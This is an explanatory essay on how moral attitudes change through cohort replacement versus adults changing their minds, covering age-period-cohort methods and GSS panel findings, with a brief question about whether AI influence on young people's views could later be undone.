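# Cohort replacement and changed minds: how moral attitudes shift, and whether AI's influence on the young could be undone

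## Two ways a society's moral views can change

The share of people who approve of a practice, such as sex before marriage or the legal use of marijuana, can change greatly within a few decades. Sociologists and demographers explain such changes in two ways. Some people change their minds, and older people die while younger people with different views reach adulthood. Researchers call the second kind of change cohort replacement. A birth cohort is everyone born in the same year or span of years, such as the 1960s.

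The national figure alone does not show which of the two has happened. If a society has become more tolerant, millions of people may have changed their minds, or less tolerant older people may have died while more tolerant young people reached adulthood. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*, argue that societies do not change their beliefs, but individuals do, and the mix of individuals in the population also changes.

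### A town of 100 adults

In a hypothetical town of 100 adults, 40 approve of some practice. Some years later, 50 do. Either of the following histories would produce this rise.

One way a society's moral views can shift is within-person change, in which individuals change their minds. For example, a town might keep the same 100 residents while ten of them come to approve of something they used to disapprove of.

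In the other, nobody changes their mind. Twenty old residents die, of whom 4 approved, and 20 young people reach adulthood, of whom 14 approve. Among the other 80 residents, the same 36 approve throughout, so total support rises from 40 to 50.

The effect of replacement depends on how many people leave and how much the newcomers' views differ from theirs. In the town, a fifth of the adults die and young people take their places. Approval is 20% among those who die and 70% among the young people, so overall approval rises by a fifth of that 50-point gap, or 10 points. If the gap were only 10 points, the same number of deaths would have raised approval by 2 points.

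In real populations both processes happen at once, and they can move opinion in opposite directions. Suppose the 20 old residents die and the 20 young ones arrive as before, but ten of the people who stay turn against the practice. Support ends at 40, where it began, so polls would show no change. Marsden, Smith and Hout (2020) describe something similar for job satisfaction in the United States in *Tracking US Social Change Over a Half-Century*. Replacement pushed it down, rising satisfaction within cohorts pushed it up, and the overall level barely moved. When both processes push the same way, opinion shifts fast. Their two examples are attitudes to homosexuality and to legal marijuana.

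Within-cohort change is change over time in the average view of people born in the same years. Writers on the subject sometimes treat it as the same thing as people changing their minds, but either can happen without the other. Suppose the town has 25 residents born in the 1960s, and 10 of them approve of the practice in both years. There is no within-cohort change, yet ten people may have changed their minds, five coming to approve and five turning against the practice. Conversely, if the disapproving members of a cohort die sooner or move away, its average approval rises even though nobody in it has changed their mind.

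### Age, period and cohort effects

Younger and older people often disagree on moral questions. Whether the younger view eventually prevails depends on why they disagree.

An age effect is a difference due to how old people are. Young Americans vote less than older ones, but Pew Research Center noted in 2015 that Baby Boomers (born 1946 to 1964) also took little part in politics when they were young and had since become some of the country's most reliable voters. A period effect is a difference due to the year in which researchers ask, because something has affected everybody at once. Americans of all generations lost trust in their government in the early and middle 1970s, during the Watergate scandal and the end of the Vietnam War. That loss of trust largely lasted, but the surge of patriotism after the attacks of September 11, 2001 was short-lived. A cohort effect is a difference due to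 when people were born, usually because they grew up under particular conditions. Many Americans who came of age during the Great Depression leaned towards the Democratic Party for the rest of their lives.

Cohort replacement can change a society's views only if there are cohort effects, meaning differences between generations that last as they age. If each generation in the town approved of the practice when young and lost its enthusiasm with age, the gap between young and old would be the same in every decade, and overall approval would not change as long as the town's mix of ages stayed the same.

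The three effects are hard to separate because a person's age is the current year minus the year of birth, so any two of these numbers determine the third. When a pollster compares 30-year-olds with 70-year-olds in a single year, the groups differ in both age and cohort. If a researcher follows one cohort for twenty years, its members also age twenty years. Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, stress that no kind of survey avoids this problem, and that after hundreds of articles and dozens of books there is still little agreement on how to handle it. Researchers can identify bends and sudden jumps from the data, but they need an outside assumption to divide a steady, straight-line trend among the three effects.

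Pew Research Center's analysis of opinion on marijuana shows how researchers try to separate the effects of age, period and cohort. Between 1978 and 1990 the share of Baby Boomers who wanted the drug legalised fell from 47% to 17%. They may have been settling down, since the oldest were in their forties by 1990. But Pew's analysts also looked at Generation X, whose oldest members were then in their early to mid-twenties. Only 21% of them favoured legalisation, against 43% of Boomers at a comparable age in 1973. These young adults had not yet had time to settle down but were nearly as opposed as their elders, so the analysts put more weight on the period, a decade in which two administrations took a hard line on drugs. The inference is sensible but not proven, because a cohort effect on Generation X and an age effect on the Boomers could together produce the same figures. Pew now analyses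 generations only when it has historical data on them at similar stages of life.

### Fresh samples and repeat interviews

Researchers collect opinions over time in two main ways. In a repeated cross-section they ask a new sample the same questions each time, and in a panel they question the same people several times. The UK Data Service's *Analysing change over time* treats these as separate kinds of data. The choice matters for moral attitudes because each method misses something the other picks up.

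A pollster who draws a fresh sample of the town in both years and records everyone's year of birth can check whether residents born in the 1960s, for example, gave the same answers on average in both years. If every cohort's average stays flat while the town's average rises, replacement explains the rise. If the averages rise within cohorts, something besides replacement is contributing. She cannot see the five residents who changed their minds one way and the five who changed them the other, because she interviews the same person twice only by accident. The next section gives the arithmetic for dividing a trend between replacement and change within cohorts.

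A pollster who goes back to the original residents will see all ten, but people drop out of panels. Hillygus and Snell (2017) list this attrition among the challenges peculiar to panel surveys, and it does the most harm when the people who leave differ from those who stay. She will also miss the 20 young newcomers unless she adds them to her list, so a panel that only follows its first members cannot measure replacement.

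Most of the research on changing moral attitudes rests on the General Social Survey (GSS), a nationally representative survey of US adults that began in 1972. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, describes it in *About the GSS* as a tool for monitoring trends in opinions, attitudes and behaviour. The GSS is a repeated cross-section, in which interviewers ask a new sample the same core questions in the same words each round. Between 2006 and 2014 the GSS team also re-interviewed some respondents two and four years after their first interview, which gives researchers a short panel.

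The GSS covers only the United States, and until 2006 it covered only English speakers there. Its findings about how Americans' views change may not hold elsewhere. Comparable data exist for other countries. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey, for example, used the World Values Survey to follow eight countries from 1981 to 2020.

### Mannheim and Ryder

Striessnig and Lutz (2016), in *Demographic Metabolism at Work*, find the idea that societies change as the young take over in the pre-Socratic philosophers and in Confucian writing. They remark that such an obvious idea had inspired surprisingly little systematic work. Two essays, one by a sociologist and one by a demographer, turned it into a theory.

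In *The Problem of Generations*, published in German in 1928 and in English as Mannheim (1952), the sociologist Karl Mannheim asked readers to imagine a society in which nobody is born and nobody dies. Such a society would never have "fresh contact", his term for a new person meeting a culture that older people have already built. Its members could still find themselves in new circumstances, as emigrants do. But their attitudes would probably persist once formed, and they would have to learn to forget on purpose.

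He reasoned that people absorb much of their outlook early, without noticing, and that it comes to feel like the natural view of the world. He argued that they interpret later experiences through it, and that even someone who spends the rest of their life rebelling against their upbringing is still responding to it. Mannheim thought that people begin to question things for themselves at about 17, but that this questioning reaches only the top layer of their outlook, while the deeper layers are hard to dislodge. He had no survey data. The closest he had to a measurement was the linguist Antoine Meillet's observation that a person's spoken language and dialect do not change after the age of 25, which he offered as an indirect sign of when the deeper layers become fixed. Later researchers use "the formative years" to mean adolescence and early adulthood, when they think attitudes are easiest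 to change.

Mannheim also warned against assuming that the young are progressive. He said most scholars of generations made this assumption, but he called it as false as could be and gave the German student associations of his own day as a counterexample. Young people come to the world fresh, and the direction they take depends on their circumstances.

Mannheim thought that people born at the same time formed a generation only if they also lived through the same events, so he did not regard the young people of China and Germany around 1800 as one generation. Norman Ryder, a Canadian-American demographer, wanted a group he could count. In his 1965 article "The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change", he defined a cohort as the people within a population who experience the same event in the same period. The event is usually birth but can also be marriage, and the members don't need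 to share an outlook.

Ryder called the constant arrival of new people and departure of old ones "demographic metabolism" and described it, in a phrase Striessnig and Lutz quote, as a "massive process of personnel replacement". Like Mannheim, he imagined a society of immortals, which he compared to a stagnant pond. Fosse and Winship trace much of his article's influence to his recognition that a society can change enormously even though no individual in it has changed, as in the town's second history but on a larger scale. Ryder did not promise that the change would be for the better.

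All of this assumes that adults have little flexibility once their attitudes have formed. Wolfgang Lutz, who developed Ryder's idea into a forecasting method, relaxed that assumption. He reasoned that if people keep learning throughout their lives, even a society of immortals need not stagnate. Sociologists still disagree about how much adults update their attitudes. A section below covers their two main positions, the settled dispositions model (each adult has a stable baseline opinion) and the active updating model (each revision becomes the new starting point).

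### Undoing a shift

Suppose some of the town's residents want to bring support back down from 50 to 40. What they would have to do depends on how it rose.

If ten people changed their minds, the campaigners can try to win back those ten, who all once held the old view. An argument or an event moved them once, and another might move them again, though some changed minds stay changed. The town's demography wouldn't prevent this, and it could all happen within a year. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey expect this sort of speed wherever adults update their beliefs, because news or a shock can reach every age group at once. Baby Boomers' support for legalizing marijuana fell from 47% to 17%, as described above, then recovered to 50% by 2015. Those figures are cohort averages, so they don't show that the same individuals changed their minds twice.

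If the rise came through replacement, the campaigners have nobody to win back. The 16 disapproving residents who were replaced have died. Of the 50 residents who now approve, 36 approved all along, and the 14 young people have approved for as long as they have been adults. To return approval to 40 by argument, the campaigners would have to persuade ten people of a view that none of them has held as an adult.

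They could instead wait for replacement to reverse the change, but this is slow. If an adult life lasts about 60 years and the population is steady, a town of 100 gains and loses one or two adults a year, so replacing 20 takes about twelve years. Suppose 6 of the next 20 residents to die approve of the practice. Even if none of the 20 young people who replace them approves, support falls only to 44. At that rate the campaigners need about 20 years to get back to 40, and every new adult in that time must side with them. The 14 young people whose approval raised support will be voting for another half-century.

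Argument could still work against a shift that came through replacement. How a view entered the population does not determine how firmly people will hold it, and a 25-year-old who has always approved of something may find a good reason to stop. Only data on real adults can show how often that happens. If Mannheim and Ryder were right about adults, it happens rarely, and the campaigners' best hope lies with people who have not yet grown up.

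If AI systems influence people's moral views in their formative years, and those people keep the views as they grow older, the influence would spread through the population as these cohorts replaced older ones. Later persuasion might undo the shift, or the shift might last until new cohorts grew up with different views.

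## Splitting a trend into replacement and changed minds

Researchers who have asked new samples of people the same question for decades, and recorded each person's birth year, can estimate how much of a trend came from cohort replacement and how much from change within cohorts. Sociologists often do this with linear decomposition, a method Glenn Firebaugh published in 1989 that takes one regression and two multiplications.

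### One regression and two multiplications

The researcher scores each respondent 100 if they approve and 0 if they don't, so the average score of any group is the percentage who approve. She then fits a linear regression, which means finding the equation of the following form that comes closest to the scores of all respondents in all surveys:

approval = a + b₁ × survey year + b₂ × birth year

The number a only sets the general level. The year coefficient, b₁, is the change in approval per calendar year among people born in the same year. The birth-year coefficient, b₂, is the gap in approval, within any one survey, between people born a year apart. She multiplies each coefficient by the distance its variable moved:

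within-cohort change = b₁ × (last survey year − first survey year)

cohort replacement = b₂ × (mean birth year in the last survey − mean birth year in the first)

Suppose she finds that approval rises by 0.6 points a year within cohorts and by 0.4 points for each later year of birth. Her surveys span 20 years, during which the mean birth year of adults rises by 16 years. Change within cohorts then accounts for 0.6 × 20 = 12 points and replacement for 0.4 × 16 = 6.4 points. The total is 18.4 points, about a third of it from replacement.

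The mean birth year rose by only 16 years over the 20-year period because the average adult was four years older at the end than at the start, as happens when people live longer or have fewer children. This ageing slows replacement. If the population's mix of ages had stayed the same, the mean birth year would have risen by 20 years and replacement would have added 8 points.

A straight line fitted to yes-or-no answers can climb past 100%. A logistic regression avoids this by keeping its predictions between 0 and 100%. But Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, give most weight to the straight-line version, because the size of a change in the logistic regression also depends on how many people approved at the start. Replacement accounted for 37% of their 1973–2018 trend with the straight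 line and 45% with the logistic regression.

The same split is possible without a regression on single birth years. Davis, in *Changeable Weather in a Cooling Climate Atop the Liberal Plateau*, used tables of five-year age groups to follow 42 GSS questions from the early 1970s to the late 1980s. On a question about free speech for communists, 72% of people aged 20 to 24 in 1972–74 gave the tolerant answer. Five years later, 68% of a new sample from the same cohort, then aged 25 to 29, gave that answer.

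Other cohorts mostly moved the same way. Davis measured the changes with a statistic called Yule's Q, and by his rule of thumb a Q of 0.08 equals about 4 percentage points. Tolerance fell by about that much within cohorts in the late 1970s. Replacement raised it by about 3 points, as tolerant young adults took the places of less tolerant old ones. The overall figure fell by less than a point, so anyone looking only at the national trend would have seen almost no change.

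### Where ageing hides

Age is missing from the regression, and the researcher cannot simply add it, because the survey year and the birth year already determine it. Its effect has not gone away, though. Suppose approval truly depends on all three, with a slope of α points per year of age, π per calendar year and γ per year of birth:

approval = a + α × age + π × survey year + γ × birth year

Replacing age with survey year minus birth year and collecting the terms gives:

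approval = a + (α + π) × survey year + (γ − α) × birth year

So the year coefficient is the period slope plus the age slope, and the birth-year coefficient is the cohort slope minus the age slope. Kranjac and Wagmiller accept that the method does not separate these effects. Their replacement figure mixes cohort and age effects, and their within-cohort figure mixes period and age effects.

Suppose people lose 0.2 points of approval with each year of age. The period slope must then be 0.8, because 0.8 − 0.2 gives the 0.6 the researcher found. The cohort slope must be 0.2, because 0.2 + 0.2 gives her 0.4. The total is still 18.4 points: 16 from the period plus 3.2 from later birth, minus 0.8 because the average adult is four years older. Every row of the following table fits her data equally well.

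| Age slope | Period slope | Cohort slope | Rise over the next 20 years if the period trend stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 points |
| −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 points |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 8 points |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 12 points |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1.0 | 20 points |

This is the age-period-cohort identification problem. Fosse and Winship (2019) stress in *Bounding Analyses of Age-Period-Cohort Effects* that the slopes would remain unknown even with an infinitely large sample, because the rows predict the same approval for every person in every year.

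The choice of row affects the forecast in the last column, which assumes that whatever was moving everybody at once stops and that the mix of ages stays steady from then on. If the top row is true, the young approve more only because they are young, generations don't differ, and approval stops rising immediately. If the bottom row is true, people's approval has only ever depended on when they were born and how old they are, and overall approval keeps rising by a point a year as cohorts replace one another. If all three trends continue instead, every row gives the same forecast.

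The decomposition can even show a large replacement effect where there are no cohort effects. In a society with a steady age mix, where every generation loses 0.4 points of approval with each year of age and nothing else changes, the method would give −8 points within cohorts and +8 from replacement over 20 years. Both figures are arithmetically correct, since people lost approval as they aged and more approving young people replaced the old. But the young people's higher approval is not a new outlook, and they will lose it as they age.

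Firebaugh criticised tables like Davis's because people in the same five-year band still differ in birth year, and Willard Rodgers replied that a finer method also runs into the identification problem. Davis granted both points but defended the split. He argued that a cohort surveyed at two dates is the same group of people, apart from sampling error, while the old and the young in one survey are different people. The method therefore separates change within cohorts from turnover, though it cannot tell whether a cohort moved because it got older or because of events. Davis is right about that separation, but a forecaster who wants to know whether today's young will keep their views needs the cohort slope, which the split does not provide.

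A change in a trend's slope can be measured without knowing the size of a steady ageing effect. Davis found that tolerance of communist speech rose by 8.8 points per decade of birth among people born up to about 1946, and fell by 4.5 points per decade among those born later. A different assumption about steady ageing would shift both numbers by the same amount, so the difference of 13.3 points per decade would remain. The change in slope also meant that cohort replacement would raise tolerance more slowly. In the late 1980s, 67% of people aged 20 to 24 gave the tolerant answer, compared with 61% of all adults and 73% of people aged 35 to 39.

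### Choosing a row

The most common way to choose a row is to assume that one of the three effects is zero. Anyone who reads Firebaugh's replacement figure as a pure cohort effect assumes that ageing has no effect, which is the middle row of the table. That may be reasonable for some attitudes. Fosse and Winship object that this approach usually assumes more than necessary, because dropping age removes its bends as well as its slope, and researchers can test for bends. They also complain that many studies omit one of the variables without mentioning the identification problem.

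A more modest-looking assumption is that two neighbouring groups are alike. In a study of tuberculosis, for example, two researchers assumed that children aged 5 to 9 and 10 to 14 had the same age effect. Rodgers warned in 1982 that a constraint like this seems trivial but is "exquisitely precise". Suppose ageing lowers approval by 0.2 points a year and the cohort slope is 0.2. Adjacent five-year age groups then differ by one point. If a researcher treats that difference as zero and assumes all effects are linear, her estimate of the age slope becomes 0 and her estimate of the cohort slope becomes 0.4. She will then report a gap of 24 points between people born 60 years apart, when the true gap is 12. She can't detect the error from the results, because models with different constraints of this kind fit equally well.

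Other researchers have looked for a general method that avoids this choice. One, the intrinsic estimator, picks from all the equally good answers the one whose squared numbers have the lowest sum. Applied directly to the three slopes in the example, this rule would pick about 0.07 for age, 0.53 for period and 0.47 for cohort. But there is no reason to expect a society's true slopes to be the ones with the lowest sum. The answer also changes with how the researcher codes the age groups and with the number of survey years. Yang Yang and Kenneth Land, who advocate the estimator, have written that it does not aim to recover the unidentifiable coefficients.

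Hierarchical age-period-cohort models have the same problem in a less visible form. They fit a smooth curve for age but treat the effects of survey years and birth cohorts as random draws from bell curves centred on zero. This assumption produces a single set of estimates, in which the cohort slope tends to be close to zero. The reason appears to be that surveys usually contain many more cohorts than years, so a steady cohort trend counts as more random variation than an equal period trend. Fosse and Winship ran the model on three GSS measures (having no party affiliation, trusting other people and scoring well on a vocabulary test), and each time the estimated cohort effects had no overall slope.

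This is a serious flaw for studying replacement, because the model nearly assumes that lasting differences between generations do not build up in any direction. In the example, it would push the estimates towards the top row. Some applied researchers now guard against this. *Digital exclusion among middle-aged and older adults in China* (2026) uses a hierarchical model but also checks the range of cohort trends that its data allow.

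That check is a bounding analysis, the alternative that Fosse and Winship propose. The researcher keeps every row of the table that fits assumptions she is willing to defend, rather than settling on a single answer. In the example, she might assume that ageing never makes people more approving and that later-born cohorts are not less approving than earlier ones. Only the part of the table from the top row to the middle row fits both assumptions. There, the age slope lies between −0.4 and 0, the period slope between 0.6 and 1.0, and the cohort slope between 0 and 0.4. She can conclude that the period mattered, because its slope is positive in every remaining row, but she can't tell whether there was a cohort effect, because the cohort slope could be zero.

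Bends in the age effect narrow the range further. Suppose the researcher removes the straight-line part of the age effect, and the remaining curve drops by two points between two adjacent age groups. If she is sure that the full effect of age never goes down, the straight-line part must climb at least two points per group to make up for the drop.

Fosse and Winship tried this on US homicide arrests among men from 1980 to 2012. They assumed only that violent crime rises with age until the early twenties and falls afterwards. The cohort slope could then be anything from −1.45 to +1.43 on their scale, so even its sign was unknown. They added the assumption that homicide arrests did not fall steadily through the 1980s and early 1990s, when crack cocaine spread. This put the slope between −1.46 and −0.72. Their conclusion that crime had plummeted mainly because later cohorts differed from earlier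 ones depended on this second assumption.

That is also the main weakness of bounds. No one can check the assumptions against the same data, as Fosse and Winship admit, and a mistaken theory gives mistaken limits. But readers can see the assumptions and dispute them. In *Thinking Clearly About Age, Period, and Cohort Effects*, the psychologist Julia Rohrer recommends the approach for this reason and tries it on German attitudes to working mothers. The choice of assumptions can matter a great deal. When *Beyond age and generations* (2025), a study of personality, replaced strong assumptions with weaker ones, several traits that psychologists had thought differed between cohorts looked as though they might have changed for everybody at once.

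Researchers would learn more from better data than from cleverer assumptions. If a researcher can measure everything through which one of the three variables works, such as all the ways that growing up in a certain decade affects a person, she can estimate the effects of all three. Davis also wanted such measurements and called the statistical alternatives "hocus pocus". He tried education, since later cohorts had spent longer at school. Controlling for it removed about half of the difference between pre-war and post-war cohorts across his questions, excluding seven on which nearly everybody already gave the liberal answer. The other half remained unexplained, and researchers probably can't identify every cause for most moral attitudes.

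### Net change and gross change

Even if ageing had no effect on attitudes, the within-cohort figure would give only the net change, which is the number of people who moved towards approval minus the number who moved away. The gross change is the total number who changed their minds.

If approval of a practice rises from 40% to 52% in a cohort of 100 people, none of whom dies or leaves, then between 12 and 92 of them have changed their minds. The number is 12 if 12 people who disapproved come to approve and nobody who approved changes. It is 92 if all 40 who approved come to disapprove and 52 of the 60 who disapproved come to approve. A researcher with two fresh samples cannot tell where in this range the number falls. She needs a panel for that, and even then she has to separate real changes from careless answers.

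Kranjac and Wagmiller describe within-cohort change as individual change, and Davis similarly calls it "conversion". This shorthand does little harm when a cohort moves a long way in one direction, since it can't gain 30 points unless many of its members change their minds or leave. It is riskier when the net change is close to zero, because a reader may conclude that adults don't change their minds, when the method shows only that any changes cancelled out.

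Changes in a cohort's membership also count as within-cohort change. If 40 of the 100 people approve and 20 die, 4 of whom approved, the method records a gain of 5 points. Immigration can move the figure in either direction, because people born abroad in 1965 join the 1965 cohort when they arrive. Survey rules can also affect it. Until 2006, the GSS left out people who spoke no English, so its samples of the same cohort before and after that year come from slightly different populations.

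Survey refusals could also distort the figures if they are more common in some cohorts than in others. Gummer (2019), in *Assessing Trends and Decomposing Change*, checked the US and German general social surveys from 1980 to 2012 and found that this bias in the cohort make-up was fairly small and stable. However, the people in a cohort who answer may still hold different views from those who refuse.

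### Totals and dates

The two components add up exactly to the change the regression predicts, which can differ from the change the polls recorded. Suppose approval in every cohort stays flat for 15 years and then climbs 2 points a year for five, a rise of 10 points. A straight line fitted to the 21 annual surveys rises by only 6.8 points, because the flat years reduce its slope. The remaining 3.2 points appear in neither component.

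In real data, the two components can fail to add up to the observed change. For 1973 to 1991, Kranjac and Wagmiller report −4.6 points within cohorts and +4.8 from replacement, which sum to 0.2, but the share who saw nothing wrong with same-sex relationships rose by 3.5 points. Part of the gap may come from the starting point, since the 1973 reading was the lowest between then and 1990. A reader can check for this problem by comparing the sum of the components with the change in the polls, and should be wary of a percentage split when they disagree.

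A split that is correct for a whole period can be wrong for parts of it. In the earlier example, change within cohorts added 12 points over 20 years and replacement added 6.4. If approval within cohorts had fallen by 0.3 points a year in the first decade and risen by 1.5 a year in the second, the average would still be a rise of 0.6 a year, and the full-period results would be the same. Replacement would add 3.2 points in each decade, but change within cohorts would subtract 3 points in the first and add 15 in the second. Overall approval would therefore barely move in the first decade and rise by 18.2 points in the second. Replacement would account for about a third of the rise over 20 years, all of the tiny rise in the first decade and less than a fifth of the rise in the second.

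The sociologist Norval Glenn criticised regression-based decompositions on these grounds. Kranjac and Wagmiller responded by analysing their 45 years both as a whole and in three periods, though they concede that any cut points are arbitrary. Davis's free-speech figures depend just as much on the dates chosen. Within cohorts, tolerance of communist speech fell in the late 1970s, hardly moved in the early 1980s and rose slightly in the late 1980s, but neither change in the 1980s was large enough to rule out chance. An analyst with surveys only up to 1980 would have concluded that individual Americans were becoming less tolerant, while another decade of surveys would have shown that the decline went no further.

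## Telling lasting change from passing change in individuals

Many people give a different answer when researchers ask them the same question a second time. A woman who opposed legal marijuana in 2010 and supported it in 2012 may have changed her mind for good, been swayed for a week by an article, or misheard the question. The difference between lasting and passing change matters to anyone trying to shift a society's views, because a passing change may be gone by the next survey.

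Two interviews are not enough to distinguish these cases, but a third can help. If she changed her mind for good, she will probably support legalisation again in 2014. If she did not, she is as likely to return to her old answer as to repeat the new one. Kiley and Vaisey (2020) turned this idea into a test and applied it to the GSS panels in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*.

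### Two models of how adults answer

Kiley and Vaisey imagine asking one person the same survey question every year, such as whether a working mother can have as warm a relationship with her children as a mother who does not work. They describe two ways the person might arrive at each answer.

Under the active updating model, she starts from what she said last time and adds whatever has influenced her since:

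yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + vₜ

Here yₜ is her answer in year t, and vₜ is the sum of that year's new influences, such as a colleague with small children or a change in how television portrays working mothers. The next year she starts from the new answer, so the influence lasts until something else moves her. Her older answers do not help predict the next one, because the latest answer already includes their effect. The model does not require her to reason well, or even consciously.

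Under the settled dispositions model, she starts from the same baseline, U, every time:

yₜ = U + vₜ

She acquired this baseline before the survey began. Events can still move an answer, but the effect is gone by the next interview.

Suppose a man's baseline is 40 on a scale from 0 to 100, and a news story adds 20 points to his answer at the second of three interviews. With no other influences, he will answer 40, 60 and 60 if he updates, and 40, 60 and 40 if his disposition is settled.

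The settled model can describe even someone who has hardly thought about a question and gives answers scattered widely around a baseline, so "settled" does not mean firm. Someone who changes her mind once in 20 years and keeps the new view is an updater.

Mannheim's and Ryder's accounts of cohort replacement depend on most adults having settled dispositions. Theories in which friends, party leaders or the news reshape adult opinion depend on adults updating their views. Both models could be right about the same population, for instance if people update their views in youth and settle later, or update on some subjects and not on others.

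### Predicting the third answer

If people update, the best guess at their third answer is their second. If they are settled, the best guess is the average of the first two, because both are equally good clues to the baseline. Kiley and Vaisey put the two predictions into one equation:

expected third answer = α + φβ × second answer + (1 − φ)β × first answer

The constant α sets the general level. β (beta) measures how well the two earlier answers together predict the third, and φ (phi) is the second answer's share of the weight. If β is 0.8 and φ is 0.5, each earlier answer has a weight of 0.4. If φ is 0.75, the second has a weight of 0.6 and the first 0.2.

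If people's dispositions are settled, φ is 0.5, because the second interview is no closer to the baseline than the first. If people update their views, the first answer is out of date and φ rises towards 1, though it would reach 1 only if they also reported their views without error.

β is separate from φ. It is 0 if people answer at random and close to 1 if they answer consistently. A question on which people hold vague but unchanging views will have a low β and a φ of about 0.5.

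### Results for 183 questions

Kiley and Vaisey used three GSS panels, which began in 2006, 2008 and 2010 and whose members each gave three interviews over four years. They tested 183 items covering attitudes, self-descriptions and habits, including some scales that combine several questions. For each item they fitted the equation twice, once letting φ take any value and once fixing it at 0.5. They compared the two versions with the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises complexity.

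For 75 of the 183 items, about 40%, the version with φ fixed at 0.5 did better, so there was no evidence of updating. The other 108 showed some updating, but usually not much. Across all the items, most estimates of φ lay between 0.5 and 0.6.

One of the higher values, 0.62, came from a yes-or-no question on whether a woman who became pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 switched between the first and second interviews. If all 257 had settled dispositions and were only wavering, the order of their first two answers would not help predict the third, because each person was as likely to say no and then yes as yes and then no. About half, or 129, should therefore have repeated their new answer at the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey count the excess of 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as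 evidence of lasting change.

That subtraction probably understates the number. If 37 of the 257 people had changed for good and the other 220 had split evenly, 147 people (37 + 110) would have kept the new answer, which matches the data. By this count, 1.6% of the sample made a lasting change.

Kiley and Vaisey estimated that under 1% of adults made a lasting change on most items in the roughly two years between interviews, and that no more than 5% did on any item. They were confident that the rate was above 2% on perhaps one item in five. Counting every item the way they counted the abortion question should roughly double these figures, but lasting change would still be rare, and most switching would still be temporary change or error.

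### Differences between subjects

Gay rights was the clearest exception among the moral questions. All six items showed updating, and those on same-sex marriage and on civil liberties for gay people had the highest φ in their groups. Kiley and Vaisey had expected this. Between 2006 and 2014 leading Democrats, including President Obama, came out in favour of same-sex marriage, and some Republican leaders followed. They suggest that people revise their views when an issue is prominent and political leaders change sides on it. But this was the only issue they identified in advance as having had such a shift, so we cannot tell from their evidence whether the leaders, the publicity or the campaigners mattered most.

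More than half of the items on gender, family, race, sex, civil liberties and confidence in institutions showed no updating. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that most people's views on gender have settled by age 18. They hesitate to call views on race either settled or updating, because people answered many of the race questions so inconsistently. They single out the questions about racial stereotypes, where earlier answers barely predicted later ones. No updating on such a question does not mean that people hold a firm opinion on it.

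People reported their views on abortion consistently, and many of the abortion questions showed no updating. The questions about abortion in cases of rape or poverty did show updating, as did those about premarital and teenage sex. None of these issues was especially prominent in those years, and the researchers knew of no clear shift in elite opinion on them. They suggest the media or personal contact as possible causes.

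The most persistent changes involved more than a person's private views. Someone who starts going to church or meeting friends at a bar gets to know people who help keep the habit going, and someone who buys a gun owns it until they get rid of it. Americans who changed their party affiliation usually stuck with the new one. People over 30 showed no lasting change in whether they described themselves as liberal or conservative, which a person can change in private.

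Some apparent updating arose because the subject of the question had changed. Confidence in the leaders of the executive branch had the highest φ of any item. When Kiley and Vaisey analysed the panels separately, φ was 0.95 in the 2008–2012 panel, in which Obama replaced George W. Bush between the first two interviews, and 0.57 in the 2010–2014 panel, which fell entirely under Obama.

Age made a consistent difference on only 22 of the 108 items that showed some updating. Younger adults updated more on 14 of them, as the idea of formative years would predict. Older people updated more on the other eight, such as whether ageing parents should live with their children, perhaps because people do not face these questions until later in life.

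### A second test on the same data

The same two researchers repeated the analysis using structural equation models in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021). With these models, researchers specify how hidden quantities, such as a baseline, produce the observed answers, then check whether the result reproduces the averages, spreads and correlations in the data.

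The two theories imply different correlations when the same people answer a question three times. Suppose the first and second answers correlate at 0.7, as do the second and third. If people have settled dispositions, the first and third answers should also correlate at 0.7, because every answer reflects the same baseline. If people update their views and report them accurately, that correlation should drop to about 0.49 (0.7 × 0.7), because changes have had twice as long to build up.

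Vaisey and Kiley analysed the 183 items separately in each panel, which gave 536 data sets because a few items did not appear in all three. They fitted four versions of the updating model and two of the settled model to each data set and compared the best of each kind. The settled model did better in 71% of data sets and the updating model in 16%, while 13% were too close to call. Among the items in all three panels, the settled model did better every time for 69 items and the updating model for only three. Those three were all habits or possessions: reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home.

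The settled model fit better in 91% of the cases on social trust, 89% on gender and 86% on civil liberties. The updating model fit better in half of the cases on religious behaviour.

This result shows that the earlier finding did not depend on one particular equation, but it is not independent confirmation, because the people and the questions were the same. Its main weakness is that the verdict often changed between panels. For 58 items, each model was favoured in at least one panel. Real events may explain some of these reversals, but a single panel also contains too few people to detect a low rate of lasting change reliably. Vaisey and Kiley admit that neither of their methods can measure what proportion of people are updating.

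### What the tests can miss

The 2020 equation does not identify a lasting change as updating if it moves everybody by the same amount. Suppose all adults become 10 points more approving between the second and third interviews and stay that way. The constant α rises by 10 but φ remains at 0.5, so the result still indicates settled dispositions. Kiley and Vaisey list this among their method's limits. The problem is less severe on a yes-or-no question, because people who already said yes cannot move further, so the shift is bound to be uneven.

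The 2021 models have the same problem, since one of the two settled versions allows the average answer to move between interviews. But Vaisey and Kiley also tried a stricter version in which neither the baselines nor the average could change. By the usual standards, it fitted 83% of the data sets acceptably and 53% well. So there was probably no large shift on most questions during any four-year panel, though a shift of a point or two could easily have gone unnoticed.

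Careless answers can also hide updating. Suppose true opinions on some question have a variance of 1. Every two years, each person's opinion shifts slightly and permanently, in one direction or the other, which adds 0.1 to that variance. Errors in answering add another 0.5 to the variance of the answers in each survey. After 20 years, people's accumulated changes vary as much as their original opinions did. But φ would be only about 0.57, even though everyone is an updater, because the first answer still helps to correct the errors in the second.

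Kiley and Vaisey's results are evidence against this explanation for the low values of φ. Averaging several questions on one topic cancels out much of the error. In the imaginary population, averaging four such questions would raise φ to about 0.66. But when Kiley and Vaisey combined real questions into scales, φ did not rise, even though the scales were more consistent than the single questions. Error probably does not hide a large amount of updating, though it makes φ an imprecise measure of how much there is.

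### Rare changes over several decades

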